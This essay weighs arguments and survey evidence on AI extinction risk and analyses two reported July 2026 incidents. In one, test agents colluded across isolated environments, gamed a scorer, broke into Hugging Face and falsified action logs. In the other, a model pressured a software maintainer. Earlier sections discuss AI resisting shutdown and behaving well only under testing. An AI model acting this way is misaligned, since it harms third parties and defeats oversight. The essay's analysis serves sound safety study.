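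Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost no energy. An AI system might likewise acquire a goal that only coincided with good results in training, and later pursue it in a form nobody expected.

A very able system with such an aim would have a reason to resist being switched off or retrained, since either would interfere with that aim. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that most matter, including the stars, will eventually serve the purposes of whoever manages to harvest it. If that is an AI system with no interest in people, it could kill them without hating them, either by using the Earth for something else or as a side effect, for example through the waste heat of its computers.

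Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers can't rely on learning from their failures, as developers usually do, because safety methods have to work on the first system that can defeat humanity, and all the earlier lessons come from systems that couldn't.

The takeover could also be slow. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the general argument for existential risk from AI in order to list its gaps. In one version of that argument, AI systems gradually gain control because they are better than people at acquiring power and resources.

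Yudkowsky has put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5%, and Soares puts it above 95%. If these figures are conditional on the first step, two steps remain. Even Soares's lower figure would then require a chance of about 97.5% for each, if the two were equally likely, which is a lot of confidence to have in claims about machines nobody has built.

Reviewers have focused on these later steps. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill us, but finds that the book doesn't defend other assumptions. A December 2025 review in Lawfare lists three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI system the right aims, whether a system with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

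Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book lacks the evidence its title requires. They have a stake in the matter, since they acknowledge that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. Their complaint is fair for the third step, which nobody can test safely. The second step does imply that present systems will sometimes pursue aims their makers did not intend. But people who expect no catastrophe predict that too, so confirming it does little to show which view is right.

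### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents the main rival view. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects, but over decades. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they dispute that capability leads to power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings.

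Modern people are biologically much like their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools, including AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, not with people working unaided. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, it would be harder for an AI system to escape human control by persuading people to help it.

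Narayanan and Kapoor would also limit what each system can do. Engineers already give programs only the access they need, monitor them, make their actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. A machine that behaved badly would fail early, while little was at stake. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would then shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a cleverer system might behave well only until it had enough power. They regard this as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to help detect such deception.

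The essay calls catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, because the true risk might be zero and research could reveal whether it is. It compares this risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. The essay excludes military AI. This is a serious gap in a case against catastrophe, because armies have strong reasons to hand power to machines before a rival does.

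In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, people who expect a "normal" future seem to be assuming that machines will never become more intelligent than humans. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite assume that, because they think it makes little sense to rank minds on one scale. They also think the limits on AI's power, such as the time drug trials take, are mostly outside the machine. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that an AI system could not remove these limits by improving its own design.

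The most detailed reply to them is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It grants that intelligence is hard to define at the margin, but argues that size is too, and a jumbo jet is still clearly larger than a person. It also argues that the least cautious users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals took years to approve simple prediction tools, yet a study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it. The AI Futures Project cares most about use by AI companies, governments and armies, and regulators have little control over how an AI company uses its own models.

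Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such replies talk past them and declined to go through this one point by point. Their case is convincing for clumsy failures like the robot's, but weaker for a system that can tell when someone is testing it, because its good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reasons to expect strange aims, but much less evidence that every safeguard would fail at once.

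### What the surveys asked

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they invited. They asked some of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Since half of them answered 5% or less, the more worried half must have averaged at least 27%.

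A second group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of the same outcome from human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A third group considered only the next 100 years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives their mean estimate as 14.4%, so most of the risk that the first group saw seems to fall within a century.

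Journalists and campaigners often quote a different result from the same survey. When asked about the long-run effects of AI that can outperform people at every task, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this figure and notes that it is conditional on such AI existing. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question.

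With a 15% response rate, the share of everyone invited who held the view of the 38% could be anywhere from about 6%, if no non-respondents shared it, to 91%, if they all did. Neither extreme is plausible, but researchers who worry about AI may well be more willing to fill in a survey about it. At a public Harvard event on this risk, the audience answered almost the same question before the talk, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. These people had chosen to attend, their question specified "unimpeded" development, and they answered more than two years after the survey, when AI was much more capable.

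*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts on particular dangers debated the risks, then estimated the chance of disasters by 2100. The experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters gave it about 2%. Superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' figure because of their records, since someone who expects slow progress will see less danger this century.

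| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from any use of AI, within 100 years | 5% |
| Experts on particular dangers, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100, from any cause | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100, from any cause | 1% |
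| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment from "unimpeded" AI | 40–60% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 10% |

The last row comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked models from 33 developers the 2023 question. Agreement among 241 models is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent respondents, because the models learned from much of the same human writing, some of which discusses the 2023 survey.

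The Forecasting Research Institute runs a better-designed panel, which questions AI experts, superforecasters and the public in repeated waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that one wave asked for the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, from any source and from AI directly. A death toll is easier to verify than whether humanity has been "disempowered", which people may never agree on. Some questions specify how fast AI improves, which helps to separate disagreement about the pace of AI from disagreement about its dangers. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the panel revisited a 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating a question to a standing panel is a better way to detect changes of mind than comparing two separate surveys.

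Well-known individuals disagree even more than the surveys do, partly because they are estimating different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, though that need not mean extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as putting the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years, but only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

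Narayanan and Kapoor reject all such numbers as a basis for policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has no past cases to count and no agreed model. That is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. The surveys also show that concern about extinction is common among people who build AI, not only among its critics.

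### Two incidents in July 2026

The surveys of 2022 and 2023 came before AI agents could work for days without help. There is now some direct evidence of what such agents do when they can't reach a goal by permitted means.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done, according to beSpacific's repost of their report (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, nearly all from one week.

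*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents working separately, each in what was meant to be an isolated environment. One concluded that it couldn't complete its task legitimately and opened a channel to the others. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate because they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would reject it. Some gave up their own attempts so they could collect information for the rest. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to find out how the scorer worked. They tried to falsify records of their actions but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

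The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test on 28 July. The agents had open access to the internet, and AISI had switched off some of their safety filters to test their capabilities. The technical paper, quoted by Willison, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get its own code into a real software project and pressured the volunteer who maintained it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

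It was unclear at first whether the model had understood that its targets were real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October 2026, describes how researchers replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when questioned separately it often described such an attack as harmful. So the model could recognise the harm and still attack, and knowing more about ethics would not have been enough to stop it.

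These cases show that AI systems sometimes pursue aims their operators did not intend, against real organisations and people, and that hundreds of them can cooperate in doing so. They also weaken one of Grba's objections, that there is no reason to believe software built to pursue a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. The agents sought access to other people's computers in order to pass a test, and did not need such a purpose to do so.

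The two incidents also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not while they are developing it, because both took place during testing. But the ordinary precautions Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as tighter isolation and closer monitoring, would probably have prevented or shortened both incidents.

Neither case shows that the outcome scales up to extinction. The agents' aims were narrow and did not require anyone's death. They ran on computers that their operators could switch off, and they depended on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A system that killed everyone would have to provide these itself, with robots that don't yet exist. It would also have to defeat every defender, whereas the July agents mostly faced a test environment whose owners wrongly thought it was secure.

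The record of incidents also looks more reassuring than it should, because people can count only the misconduct they discover. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents were using unsanctioned channels in training from May, two months before the break-in, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after the week under study. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the security breach went. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let outsiders study, or at least review, the worst.

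### Is computing power the right variable?

The first step of the argument is the assumption that ability comes from computing power. That was a fair simplification when each generation of models took far more computing to train than the last, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took comparatively little. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that as training gets cheaper, governments will find it harder to prevent dangerous systems by watching large data centres.

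A model's aims may depend even less on computing power. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal OpenAI model that the investigators call "highly persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Developers can encourage persistence when training a model of any size. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, in which the model talked itself into doing something it should not. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of this behaviour, but the behaviour has become less common across Anthropic's released models over time, even as they have become more capable.

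This is evidence against a simple rule that more capable models behave worse. AISI likewise found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario. But their outputs also more often included remarks that the scenario was a test, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

Computing power matters more directly once a model is running, because it limits how many copies can work at once and how fast. Twelve hundred agents together did something that a single agent might not have managed. Even if each had needed its own H100 chip, they would have used about one part in 29,000 of the world's AI computing power. If the number of chips grows another thousandfold, a similar failure could involve far more agents, even if the model doesn't improve. The total computing power available to run AI is a better measure of this kind of danger than the amount used to train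 it.

The expected harm from a model depends on how often it attempts something harmful, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage each success does. If a new model made half as many attempts but each was ten times as likely to succeed, it would cause five times the expected harm, assuming the damage per success stayed the same. A falling rate of misconduct therefore does not by itself show that systems are getting safer.

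Published figures cover only part of the link between a system's size and the severity of harm. METR's *June 2026 progress report* grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how it tried to hide this, but neither scale measures damage. To test the link, researchers would need to run models trained with very different amounts of computing through the same scenarios, with the same access and number of copies, and record attempts, successes and simulated damage. They would also need the total hours that agents work, because a rise in incidents might only mean that people were using more agents. If severity rose with training computing under those conditions, the first step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would have a measured connection to harm. If it rose mainly with access or the number of copies, limits on those would protect people better than limits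 on training.
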